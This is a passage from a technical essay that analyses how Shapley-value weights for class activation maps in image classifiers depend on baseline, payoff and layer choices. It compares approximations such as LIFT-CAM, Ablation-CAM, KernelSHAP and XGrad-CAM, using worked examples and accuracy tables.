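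Sundararajan and Najmi also prefer the fixed baseline. They call the method Baseline Shapley, and Jung and Oh's game is a version of it with whole maps as features and zeros as the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and two other properties. Changing a feature's units must not change its attribution, and increasing a feature must not lower its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature increases. But the theorem takes the baseline as given, and its features are single numbers, whereas an activation map is a grid of numbers.

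### Duplicate maps

Networks often contain several channels that respond to nearly the same thing, and the credit then depends on how many there are. Suppose another network has two identical copies of A₁ and its head uses only the larger of their totals, so every picture gets the same score as before. A₂ now adds its 2 only if it comes before both copies, which happens in a third of the orders, so its weight falls from 1 to 2/3. The copies get 5/3 each. These weights match the formulas Kumar and colleagues derive for a duplicated feature.

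In a ranked list, A₁ would seem to have lost almost half of its importance. A heatmap is distorted less because it adds the two copies together, with a combined weight of 10/3 where A₁ alone had 3. Duplicated patterns still gain a little at the expense of patterns they overlap with, unless the head is linear.

One proposed repair is to drop the symmetry axiom and let causes enter before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. This offers little for CAM, because the channels of one layer do not cause each other. Another repair is to treat correlated features as one player. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. For CAM, this would mean clustering similar maps before computing Shapley values, which adds another choice.

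*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns the same weakness across models. According to its main theorem, no ranking of features can be all of faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (carrying nearly the same information). The same method ranks features differently for equivalent models, so two training runs could produce equally good classifiers whose most important channels differ. The theorem is about rankings, so the summed heatmaps could still look alike.

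Kumar and colleagues also criticize the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. They argue that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning and that the axiom mainly serves to make the solution unique. Young's theorem partly answers this objection because it derives the Shapley value from consistency instead of linearity. But their example of a score that is the product of several maps' totals still applies. If any map is absent, the score is zero, so all the maps get equal weights however much their totals differ.

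### Class score, class probability or both

Jung and Oh use the class score as the payoff, and Zheng and colleagues use the class probability. The choice matters even for very simple models. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the same model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision, and the explanations differed in the signs they gave to features and in which feature was most important.

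Suppose the three-map score is for "dog" and the only other class is "cat", with a score of min(4, s₁ + s₂). Fur adds the same amount to both scores, so only the collar separates them. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so the probability of "dog" is 0.5 without the collar and 0.73 with it, regardless of the fur. The Shapley weights are 0, 0 and 0.23 for the probability, but 3, 1 and 1 for the class score.

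The class score has a weakness, because adding the same quantity to every class's score would change the weights without changing any prediction. The probability also has a drawback, since its heatmap leaves out the fur and a reader might conclude that the network can recognise a dog without using the fur.

Cai shows the difference on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. With the class score as the payoff, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer. With the probability, it did not. Cai then derived how the two heatmaps are related. Write M_c for the Grad-CAM map of class c based on the class score, before the ReLU, and p_c for the probability of class c. The map based on the probability is

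p_c · Σ over all other classes k of p_k · (M_c − M_k)

The formula follows from the derivatives of softmax. Raising the score of class c slightly increases p_c at a rate of p_c · (1 − p_c), and raising the score of a rival class k slightly decreases p_c at a rate of p_c · p_k. Since 1 − p_c is the sum of the rivals' probabilities, the gradient of p_c is a weighted sum of the differences between the gradient of class c's score and that of each rival's score. Grad-CAM only averages gradients and multiplies them by the maps, so the same relation holds for the heatmaps.

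Suppose the network gives the tiger cat a probability of 0.6 and the boxer 0.4. At a cell on the boxer, the class-score maps might have 2 for "tiger cat" and 6 for "boxer". The new value is 0.6 · 0.4 · (2 − 6) = −0.96, which the ReLU sets to zero. At a cell on the cat, with 5 for "tiger cat" and 1 for "boxer", the new value is +0.96.

When the network is almost certain, every p_k is close to 0 and the whole map fades. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The heatmap based on the probability failed to highlight the animal, but the one based on the class score succeeded. A small common factor should do no harm, because rescaling removes it. The failure probably comes from rounding, since such a probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the term for the target class becomes exactly 0.

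Cai's remedy is a payoff called ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), which adds the class score y_c to the logarithm of the probability:

ReST = y_c + ln softmax(y)_c

Taking the logarithm cancels the factor p_c in front, and the heatmap becomes

M_c + Σ over all other classes k of p_k · (M_c − M_k)

If the network is certain, the sum becomes zero but M_c remains. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the cell on the cat gets 6.6 and the cell on the boxer gets 0.4.

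ReST avoids the fading by adding back the class score, but this also brings back the score's flaw. At a probability of 0.999 for the cat, and with the same class-score maps, the two cells get about 5 and 2, so the heatmap highlights the boxer again. By the linearity axiom, each ReST weight in the dog-and-cat example is the sum of the weights for the score and the log-probability, which gives 3, 1 and 1.38. Fur still gets the largest weight, although it has no effect on the decision. Masking tests are needed to tell whether ReST improves real heatmaps.

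The fading is also specific to gradients. A full Shapley calculation starts from an empty coalition, where the network is usually unsure, so the weights add up to the whole rise in probability. But the probability levels off near 1, and maps added after that point get almost no credit.

### Which layer

CAM methods usually take their maps from the last convolutional layer, which researchers expect to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. Earlier blocks give finer maps. In VGG-16, for example, the maps one block earlier have 28 by 28 cells instead of 14 by 14. But the head then contains more non-linear layers, so a single weight per map leaves out more of what the head computes.

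Even "the last layer" is ambiguous. Cai distinguishes the last convolution from the layer just before average pooling, because a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between them. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap only when the maps come from the layer just before pooling. If the maps come from the last convolution, the head includes a ReLU and the heatmaps differ. A zero in these maps also has a different meaning, because normalisation shifts the values before they reach the ReLU.

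In four Swin Transformers, Cai moved the target layer to an earlier normalisation layer in the last block. Most gradient-based CAM methods then did no better than random weights on the main masking measures. Cai suspects that simple approximations cannot capture self-attention, in which each position draws on all the others. Exact Shapley weights might do better, but they would still be computed through the same highly non-linear head.

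The choice of layer also makes the explanation depend on how a network arranges its computation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, a network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first gives them 1/4 each and x₃ gets 1/2. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 instead. A CAM method applies the Shapley value to only one game, at one layer, so the axioms hold within that game. But the players are activation maps, which depend on how the network arranges its computation, so two networks that compute the same function can have quite different maps.

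### An impossibility theorem and the nearly linear head

Suppose all these choices are settled. Does a map's weight then reveal how the score would respond if the map changed? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in PNAS in 2024, prove that in general it does not. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

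- **Complete.** This is local accuracy, measured from the model's average output on the baseline.
- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values have both properties. The user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the actual input, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Any test based only on the attribution has a worst-case rate of correct answers for each kind of behaviour. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

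An example with one map shows why. Its average activation is 3, the baseline is 0, and the head returns 6 for the picture and 0 for the baseline. The head's output could rise steadily from 0 to 6, or it could climb to 8 at an activation of 2 and then fall to 6. The weight is 6 in both cases, but making the map slightly stronger raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second. The proof constructs such models for any attribution and any local behaviour.

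The result requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a baseline of zeros normally does. It also requires the possible models to be varied enough to combine any local behaviour with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so it still applies when a whole map is treated as one feature.

When the head is linear and the baseline is zero, strengthening a map by 10% changes the score by exactly 10% of the map's Shapley weight. This holds for ResNets when the maps are taken just before average pooling. Even then, a map that is zero everywhere has a weight of 0, although the score might change a great deal if the map became active.

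It is less clear whether the theorem applies to VGG-16. Its head has only a few non-linear steps, but these include two large hidden layers, and networks of that kind can represent a wide range of non-linear functions. The second condition concerns the functions the head could represent, so having few layers does not by itself exempt VGG-16 from the theorem.

A user who has the trained head can do better by checking how close it is to linear. If its score differs from that of some linear head by at most ε in every coalition, each Shapley weight differs from the linear one by at most 2ε, because a Shapley weight is an average of differences between the scores of two coalitions. A score of 20 shared among 512 maps averages about 0.04 per map, so ε would have to be well below 0.02 before one could trust a typical weight. Jung and Oh's comparison of random orders suggests that VGG-16 is often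 far from meeting this condition.

The theorem also describes a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets, three of them image data sets. They checked whether attributions could predict which way a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image features were single pixels, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about whole activation maps.

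A Shapley weight is by definition an average effect of removing evidence, whereas the theorem concerns small changes to the evidence. A defender of these weights can fairly reply that a heatmap is about removal. However, people also use heatmaps to check whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray that it should ignore, and sensitivity to such a feature is one of the questions Bilodeau and colleagues cover. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases in which exact Shapley values give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one.

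Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that, for ten watermark pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

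## Computing the weights: sampling, ablation and DeepLIFT

The baseline, payoff and layer determine the Shapley weights, but nobody can compute these weights exactly for a typical non-linear head. For the 512 maps of VGG-16, the exact formula needs the class scores of 2⁵¹² coalitions, a 155-digit number. Researchers therefore approximate the weights, and each approximation loses one of the properties that motivated using the Shapley value.

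A coalition changes only the input to the head, so the earlier layers process the image just once. After that, the compute a method needs depends mostly on how many times it runs the head.

### Sampling random orders

The most direct approximation is to average over a limited number of orders. Jung and Oh call this SHAP-CAM. (The Shap-CAM of Zheng and colleagues is a different method, with positions as players.) Their algorithm keeps a running total for each map:

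1. Set all the totals to zero.
2. Draw a random order of the maps and replace every map with zeros.
3. Switch on the next map in the order, run the head, and add the change in the class score to that map's total.
4. Repeat step 3 until every map is on, then go back to step 2 for the next order.
5. After the last order, divide each total by the number of orders.

Step 3 compares the scores before and after a map is turned on, but the score before is already known from turning on the previous map. The coalitions with no maps and with all the maps are the same in every order, so they need to be scored only once. For 512 maps, m orders therefore take 511m + 2 passes through the head. For one picture, that is 51,102 passes for 100 orders and about 5.1 million for 10,000.

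In the three-map example, the maps have totals of 4, 2 and 1, and the class score is min(4, s₁ + s₂) + s₃ = 5. The Shapley weights are 3, 1 and 1. If the algorithm draws only the order A₁, A₂, A₃, the weights are 4, 0 and 1. This is van Batenburg's fixed-order rule, which has local accuracy and consistency but lacks symmetry. Drawing more orders gradually restores symmetry.

To find out how many orders are enough, Jung and Oh repeated the whole calculation and compared the results. With one order, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.876 on ImageNet and 0.384 on PASCAL VOC. It rose to 0.987 and 0.860 with ten orders, and to 0.999 and 0.983 with a hundred. With 10,000 orders it was above 0.9998 on all three of their data sets, and they treat those weights as exact.

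These figures follow a simple pattern. Averaging m orders divides the squared error by m, and the errors of two independent runs point in unrelated directions, so the similarity between runs should be about

1 / (1 + r/m)

where r is the squared error of a single order relative to the squared length of the exact weights. The figure of 0.384 for one order on PASCAL VOC gives r ≈ 1.6. The formula then predicts 0.862 for ten orders and 0.984 for a hundred, almost exactly what Jung and Oh measured. It also gives a rough idea of how close one run comes to the exact weights. Only one of the two vectors then contains an error, so the similarity is about the square root of the similarity between runs. On PASCAL VOC, that is 0.62 for one order and 0.93 for ten.

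### Removing one map at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed a much cheaper measurement as an alternative to gradients. The weight of a map is the fraction by which the class score falls when only that map is off:

wₖ = [ F(all maps) − F(all maps except k) ] / F(all maps)

This takes 512 passes for VGG-16, plus one for the full score. Cai notes that methods with one pass per map are typically hundreds of times slower than gradient-based ones, but this is still only about as many passes as a single random order needs.

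The numerator is what map k adds to the score when it joins last. In the three-map example, removing A₁ lowers the score from 5 to 3, removing A₂ leaves it at 5, and removing A₃ lowers it to 4, so the numerators are 2, 0 and 1. Jung and Oh point out that Ablation-CAM therefore approximates the Shapley weights, although it uses only one coalition for each map. In the Shapley formula for 512 maps, that coalition has a weight of 1/512.

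Leaving out one map at a time does not preserve local accuracy. The differences add up to 3, but the score is 5. The missing 2 is evidence of fur that both A₁ and A₂ can supply, so removing only one of them does not reveal it. Redundancy can make this error much worse. In the earlier network with two identical copies of A₁, removing either copy does not change the score, so each gets a weight of 0 instead of its Shapley weight of 5/3. A₂ also gets 0, and the heatmap shows only the collar.

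The raw differences satisfy consistency, because a map that adds at least as much to every coalition as before also adds at least as much when it joins last. Strictly speaking, dividing by the full score breaks consistency, since a map's fraction can fall when another map becomes more important. If the score is positive, the division doesn't affect the heatmap, because rescaling removes any common positive factor. But the score can be negative for a class with a low predicted probability, and dividing by it then reverses the sign of every weight.

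Measuring how much the score rises when each map is switched on alone would correct the weights in the example. These rises are 4, 2 and 1, and averaging them with the differences of 2, 0 and 1 gives the exact Shapley weights, 3, 1 and 1. This works for any head in which maps interact only in pairs. The joint effect of two maps is absent when each is on alone and counts in full for both when each is added last, so the average gives each map half of it. The method takes about 1,024 passes. It gives only an approximation when three or more maps interact, as they surely do in VGG-16.

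### One backward pass with DeepLIFT

Gradients take only one backward pass to compute, but they can miss a map's contribution when the score saturates. In the example, the fur total is 6 and the cap is 4, so a slightly stronger A₁ or A₂ would not change the score. The gradient weights are 0, 0 and 1, and Grad-CAM would highlight only the collar.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which uses a single backward pass, as gradient methods do, but measures the effect of large changes instead of small ones. It runs the network on the real input and on a reference input that represents the absence of features, then takes the difference, Δ, between each unit's two values. DeepLIFT divides the difference in the output among the inputs so that their contributions add up to it exactly, which is equivalent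 to local accuracy.

The contribution of an input divided by the input's own difference is its multiplier. Multipliers play the part of slopes, and they combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule:

multiplier from x to z = Σⱼ (multiplier from x to yⱼ) · (multiplier from yⱼ to z)

where the yⱼ are the units between x and z. For a linear step, the multiplier is the learned weight. For a non-linear step with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets it to

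Δ(output) / Δ(input)

which is the average slope between the reference and the actual value. When the input barely differs from its reference, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is a normal backward pass in which this ratio replaces the derivative of each non-linear step. Implementing it therefore only requires overriding a few gradient operations, which is why Jung and Oh chose the Rescale rule.

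Their method, LIFT-CAM, applies DeepLIFT to the head alone, with maps of zeros as the reference. Each cell's contribution is its multiplier times its activation, and the weight of a map is the sum over its cells:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ (multiplier of cell i, j in map k) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, the fur total rises from 0 for the blank maps to 6 for the picture, and the capped value rises from 0 to 4, so the cap's multiplier is 4/6, or 2/3. The cells of A₁ hold 3 and 1, so they contribute 2 and 0.67, or 2.67 together. The two active cells of A₂ contribute 0.67 each, or 1.33 together. The collar does not pass through the cap, so A₃ gets 1. The total is 5, as local accuracy requires.

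| Method | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | Total | Cosine similarity to the Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (LIFT-CAM) | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Gradient (Grad-CAM) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

DeepLIFT divides the capped score of 4 in the ratio of the maps' totals, 2 to 1. The Shapley ratio is 3 to 1, because A₁ can reach the cap alone and A₂ cannot. DeepLIFT applies the same average slope to both maps, so it cannot reflect that difference. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) describes similar behaviour when two inputs always have the same value, with DeepLIFT crediting them in proportion to their learned weights and not moving them towards equal shares.

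DeepLIFT does not satisfy consistency. Suppose another head computes max(s₁, s₂) + s₃, which takes the larger fur total instead of capping the sum. For this picture, the two heads return the same score for every coalition. With both fur maps on, for instance, the fur part is 4 under either head. Each map therefore adds the same amount to every coalition under both heads, so consistency requires the same weights, but DeepLIFT gives different ones. A network can compute the maximum as s₂ + ReLU(s₁ − s₂). The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. A₁ contributes 4 through the ReLU. A₂ contributes 2 directly and −2 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The weights are 4, 0 and 1, compared with 2.67, 1.33 and 1 for the capped head.

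Lundberg and Lee had already inferred that DeepLIFT must violate consistency, because it satisfies local accuracy and missingness but is not the Shapley value. That inference relied on their flawed uniqueness theorem, but the example shows that the conclusion is right. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) raises the related objection that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input, because it depends on the intermediate steps of the calculation. Shapley values depend only on the payoffs, so *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that ignore how a network is built.

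Shrikumar and colleagues knew about this kind of failure and gave the example of the minimum of two inputs, where the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller one. To fix this, they proposed the RevealCancel rule, which separates the positive and negative contributions to each non-linear unit and computes the Shapley values of the two groups as if each were a player. For the head with the maximum, this gives the correct values of 3, 1 and 1. For the capped head it changes nothing, because both fur maps push the total in the same direction and so fall in the same group. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got worse results with the Rescale rule than with RevealCancel, so LIFT-CAM may have given up some accuracy for convenience.

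The head of VGG-16 begins with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of cells. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to pass credit back through this operation. The choice hardly matters for LIFT-CAM, because max pooling compares cells only within a map, and LIFT-CAM sums the credit over the whole map, whichever cells receive it. The errors must therefore come from the later hidden layers, which combine all the maps.

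Biases, the constants that a network adds inside each layer, also cause problems for methods of this kind. In LIFT-CAM, the reference values of the hidden units are those the head computes from blank maps, and they are usually not zero. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as DeepLIFT with every unit's reference fixed at zero. Fixing the references at zero can assign some of the score to the biases instead of the maps, which probably explains why Jung and Oh found that their LRP-based weights lacked local accuracy.

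### Linear heads

All these differences vanish if the head is linear. Map k then adds the same amount to the score in every order, as an earlier section showed:

cₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

Here Wₖ(i, j) is the head's learned number for a cell. Each method gives cₖ, up to scale:

- **Sampling.** The first random order already gives the exact Shapley weights, and further orders only repeat them.
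- **Ablation-CAM.** Removing map k from the full set lowers the score by cₖ. The weight is cₖ divided by the class score, which is the same number for every map.
- **DeepLIFT.** There are no non-linear steps, so the multiplier of each cell is its learned weight Wₖ(i, j). Multiplying by the activation and adding up the cells gives cₖ.

If the class score is positive, all three sets of weights give the same heatmap after rescaling. A ResNet therefore needs no approximation. The gradient of a linear head at each cell is Wₖ(i, j), so one backward pass is enough to compute the exact Shapley weights by multiplying the gradients by the activations and summing over each map. Jung and Oh accordingly report a single set of masking scores for Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM on ResNet-50. The argument requires the maps from just before average pooling, because a ReLU still follows the last convolution.

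Grad-CAM is an exception to this agreement because its weights leave out the activations, so they differ from the Shapley weights in the same way as the original CAM's learned weights. Desai and Ramaswamy expected Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM to perform almost equally on ResNet-50 because it has no hidden layers after the convolutions. The gap in one masking score was 0.7 percentage points on ResNet-50, against 4.3 on AlexNet, but similar scores do not mean that the heatmaps are the same.

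### How close the approximations come on VGG-16

When the head is not linear, the only way to test how well a shortcut works is to compare its weights with nearly exact ones. Jung and Oh did this for VGG-16 on 500 random images from each of three data sets, using weights from 10,000 random orders as the standard. The table gives the average cosine similarities and, from their supplement, results for KernelSHAP, a regression method.

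| Method | Passes per picture | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 1 backward | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Ablation-CAM | 512 forward | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 backward | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Score-CAM | 512 forward, whole network | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 coalitions | 512 forward | 0.708 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| KernelSHAP, 5,120 coalitions | 5,120 forward | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

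Of the existing CAM methods, LIFT-CAM comes closest to the Shapley values, and it takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM. By the formula for random orders, its one backward pass is as accurate as sampling three or four orders on ImageNet and seven to nine on the other two data sets. Sampling that many orders would take between about 1,500 and 4,600 passes through the head. Ablation-CAM is surprisingly accurate for a method that evaluates one coalition per map. It matches the accuracy of roughly two to six orders with the computation of one.

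At a cosine similarity of 0.98, the error is still about 20% as long as the vector of weights, even after the best possible rescaling. At 0.918, it is about 40% as long. In the three-map example, DeepLIFT reaches 0.99 even though it makes A₁ only twice as important as A₂, when it should be three times as important.

Jung and Oh attribute Ablation-CAM's slightly lower similarity to its lack of local accuracy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because cosine similarity ignores scale. Multiplying the leave-one-out weights of 2, 0 and 1 by 5/3 makes them add up to the correct total of 5, but the similarity stays at 0.94. The more likely cause is that ablation measures only what a map adds when it joins last, which is unrepresentative when its evidence overlaps with that of other maps.

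The low figures for Grad-CAM also partly reflect a difference in units. A Grad-CAM weight is an effect per unit of activation and a Shapley weight is the effect of the whole map, so the two would differ even if the gradients were perfect. For the earlier pair of maps with equal learned weights but Shapley weights of 6 and 1, the similarity is only 0.81 with exact gradients. Multiplying the gradients by the activations before the comparison would have separated this difference from the effect of saturation. XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two other gradient-based methods, scored between 0.33 and 0.41. Score-CAM's similarity is limited because, according to Cai, it passes its 512 scores through a softmax. This makes every weight positive, and no set of positive weights can closely match a set with many negative ones.

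LIFT-CAM gets worse as the head gets deeper, because it replaces the real behaviour of each extra non-linear step with an average slope. When Jung and Oh took the maps from one convolutional layer earlier in VGG-16, its similarity on ImageNet fell from 0.980 to 0.924, and another layer back it fell to 0.879. The method is therefore least reliable in the earlier blocks, whose larger grids would give users a finer heatmap.

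### Regression and learned estimators

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, treats the problem as one of curve fitting. It draws some coalitions, records the score of each, and looks for the additive formula that fits those scores best. With M players, a coalition of size s counts in the fit with a weight of

(M − 1) / [ (M choose s) · s · (M − s) ]

where (M choose s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to be exact there. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all the coalitions with these weights gives the Shapley values.

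The three-map example is easy to check because the squared errors for all six coalitions between the empty set and the full set have the same weight, 1/3. The Shapley weights of 3, 1 and 1 predict a score that is 1 too low for four of these coalitions, so the squared errors add up to 4. DeepLIFT's weights also add up to 5, but their squared errors add up to 4.44, and no weights that add up to 5 can get below 4. By this measure, the Shapley value is therefore the best additive summary, though it can still be a poor fit.

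With 512 coalitions, KernelSHAP has barely as many data points as unknowns, and its similarity on ImageNet is only 0.708. One random order takes about as many passes and should reach roughly 0.94. With 5,120 coalitions, KernelSHAP reaches 0.962 on PASCAL VOC, compared with about 0.93 for ten random orders. It also beats LIFT-CAM on all three data sets, but needs thousands of times as many passes. KernelSHAP with 5,120 coalitions seems the better choice for someone who needs a few careful heatmaps of a network with a non-linear head.

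Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, averages DeepLIFT attributions over several references. Jung and Oh point out that it gives the same weights as LIFT-CAM in their game, because the only reference is the maps of zeros. The weights would differ if absent maps took values from a set of other pictures. Lundberg and Lee also allow the backward pass to use exact Shapley values for simple components, and they give a fast algorithm for the maximum of several inputs. For the head with max(s₁, s₂), that would produce the correct values of 3, 1 and 1.

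Researchers have kept looking for faster estimators, mostly with input features as the players. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) is an early example for neural networks. More recent methods train a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses a regression like KernelSHAP's as the training objective, so it needs no exact Shapley values for training. Once trained, its estimator explains 1,000 small images in 1.42 seconds, compared with 17.89 seconds for Grad-CAM on the same graphics card. FastSHAP, an earlier learned estimator, is equally fast.

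One could train such an estimator on activation maps, with one output per map. It would need separate training for each network and target layer, and its errors on an unusual picture would be hard to notice. Panda and colleagues also estimate a weighted variant of the Shapley value, which counts small and large coalitions differently. This variant keeps symmetry, linearity and the dummy-player axiom but not efficiency, so the weights would no longer add up to the class score. A learned estimator would add nothing for the last layer of a ResNet, where a single backward pass already gives the exact answer, but it might be worth training for the earlier layers where LIFT-CAM falls short.

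## From weights to heatmap: what the axioms no longer guarantee

Local accuracy, symmetry and consistency are properties of a rule that assigns a weight to each activation map. To produce the heatmap the reader sees, a CAM method multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the products, sets negative values to zero, rescales the result and enlarges it to the size of the picture. The local accuracy that Jung and Oh establish means only that the weights add up to the class score minus the score for blank maps. The axioms don't cover the later steps, so the heatmap can lose the properties they guaranteed for the weights.

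### The heat does not add up to the score

In the three-map example, the class score is 5, and the Shapley weights of A₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0), A₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) and A₃ = (0, 0, 0, 1) are 3, 1 and 1. Before rescaling, the heatmap is

3 · (3, 1, 0, 0) + 1 · (0, 0, 1, 1) + 1 · (0, 0, 0, 1) = (9, 3, 1, 2)

The heatmap's cells add up to 15, three times the score of 5. Rescaling would fix the total but not the maps' shares, which have also changed. A₁ accounts for 3 of the 5 points in the score (60%) but 12 of the 15 units of heat (80%). A₃ accounts for 20% of the score but 7% of the heat.

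The cause is easiest to see when the head is average pooling followed by one linear layer. The Shapley weight of a map is then its learned weight wₖ times its average activation mₖ, so the heatmap is

Σₖ wₖ · mₖ · Aₖ

The original CAM is Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ, without the mₖ. With Shapley weights, the activations count twice, once in the weight and once in the map. For this head, the original CAM breaks down the class score exactly by position, but the Shapley version generally doesn't unless all the maps have the same average.

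The extra factor can move the hottest spot. Take a grid of 16 cells and two maps, each with a learned weight of 2. The first map responds to grass, with an activation of 4 in twelve cells and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to a beak, with an activation of 8 in one cell outside the grass and 0 elsewhere. Their average activations are 3 and 0.5, and multiplying these by the learned weight gives Shapley weights of 6 and 1. CAM gives each grass cell 2 · 4 = 8 and the beak cell 2 · 8 = 16. With Shapley weights, each grass cell gets 6 · 4 = 24 and the beak cell gets 1 · 8 = 8. The beak cell contributes twice as much to the score as each grass cell but gets a third as much heat.

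The heatmap also depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. Training could just as well have produced a network in which A₃ is twice as strong and the head responds to it half as strongly. Every coalition would have the same score, so the Shapley weights would still be 3, 1 and 1. But the heatmap would change from (9, 3, 1, 2) to (9, 3, 1, 3).

Activation maps need a common scale even if, as a defender of Shapley weights could argue, the heatmap was never meant to divide up the score. On this view, a Shapley weight measures how much a pattern matters and the activation map only shows where the pattern is, so a map should not count for more just because its numbers are large.

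Dividing each Shapley weight by its map's total ensures that the total heat from each map equals its Shapley value. In the example, the weights become 3/4, 1/2 and 1, and the heatmap becomes (2.25, 0.75, 0.5, 1.5), which adds up to 5. The bottom-right cell, where the collar is, rises from 22% of the hottest cell's value to 67%. Doubling A₃ and halving the head's response to it no longer changes the heatmap. The division is safe for maps that come straight out of a ReLU. In networks whose maps contain negative values, a map's total can be close to zero, which would make its weight very large.

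### XGrad-CAM

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, had already arrived at this kind of division by another route. They proposed two axioms that apply to the weight multiplied by the map, and so to the heatmap itself (before the ReLU):

- **Sensitivity.** The heat that a map supplies equals the fall in the class score when that map alone is set to zero.
- **Conservation.** The heat of all the maps adds up to the class score.

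Some heads make it impossible to satisfy both sensitivity and conservation. In the three-map example, removing A₁, A₂ or A₃ alone lowers the score by 2, 0 or 1, respectively, so sensitivity requires a total of 3, but conservation requires 5.

Fu and colleagues looked for weights that keep the violations small. In a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, the class score equals the sum of every activation times its gradient, plus a remainder that comes from the biases. They ignored this remainder and a similar term in the sensitivity condition. Each map should then supply as much heat as its activations times their gradients add up to, which gives the weight

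wₖ = Σᵢⱼ [ Aₖ(i, j) / sₖ ] · ∂(score)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where sₖ is the map's total. Grad-CAM takes the plain average of a map's gradients, and XGrad-CAM takes an average in which each cell counts in proportion to its activation.

If the head is linear, activations times gradients add up to the map's Shapley value, so the XGrad-CAM weight is exactly the Shapley value divided by the map's total activation. With average pooling, this weight is the learned weight divided by the number of cells, so XGrad-CAM produces the same heatmap as the original CAM.

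For a non-linear head, the remainder can be large. The capped head in the three-map example has gradients of 0 for the fur maps and 1 for the collar, so XGrad-CAM highlights only the collar. The heat adds up to 1, and the other 4 points are in the remainder. Fu and colleagues measured the ignored terms on 1,000 images and found them small on average in the last layers of five networks, including VGG-16, but large in earlier layers.

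They then compared four methods on VGG-16. The first two columns of the table give the average violation of each axiom on ImageNet, relative to the quantity that the heat should match. The third gives the relative fall in the class probability after they blended the part of each image under the hottest fifth of its heatmap into the average colour. For the last, five people looked at visualisations of 100 PASCAL VOC pictures, each with objects of two classes, and said which class was highlighted.

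| Method | Sensitivity violation | Conservation violation | Fall in class probability | Class named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.3% | 30.3% | 46.9% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 100% | far above 100% | 49.4% | 31% |
| Ablation-CAM (modified) | 0% | 14.5% | 48.4% | 70% |
| XGrad-CAM | 8.5% | 5.1% | 49.1% | 70% |

The modified Ablation-CAM divides each leave-one-out difference by the map's total instead of by the class score, so it satisfies sensitivity by construction. It took 0.735 seconds per picture, compared with 0.021 for XGrad-CAM.

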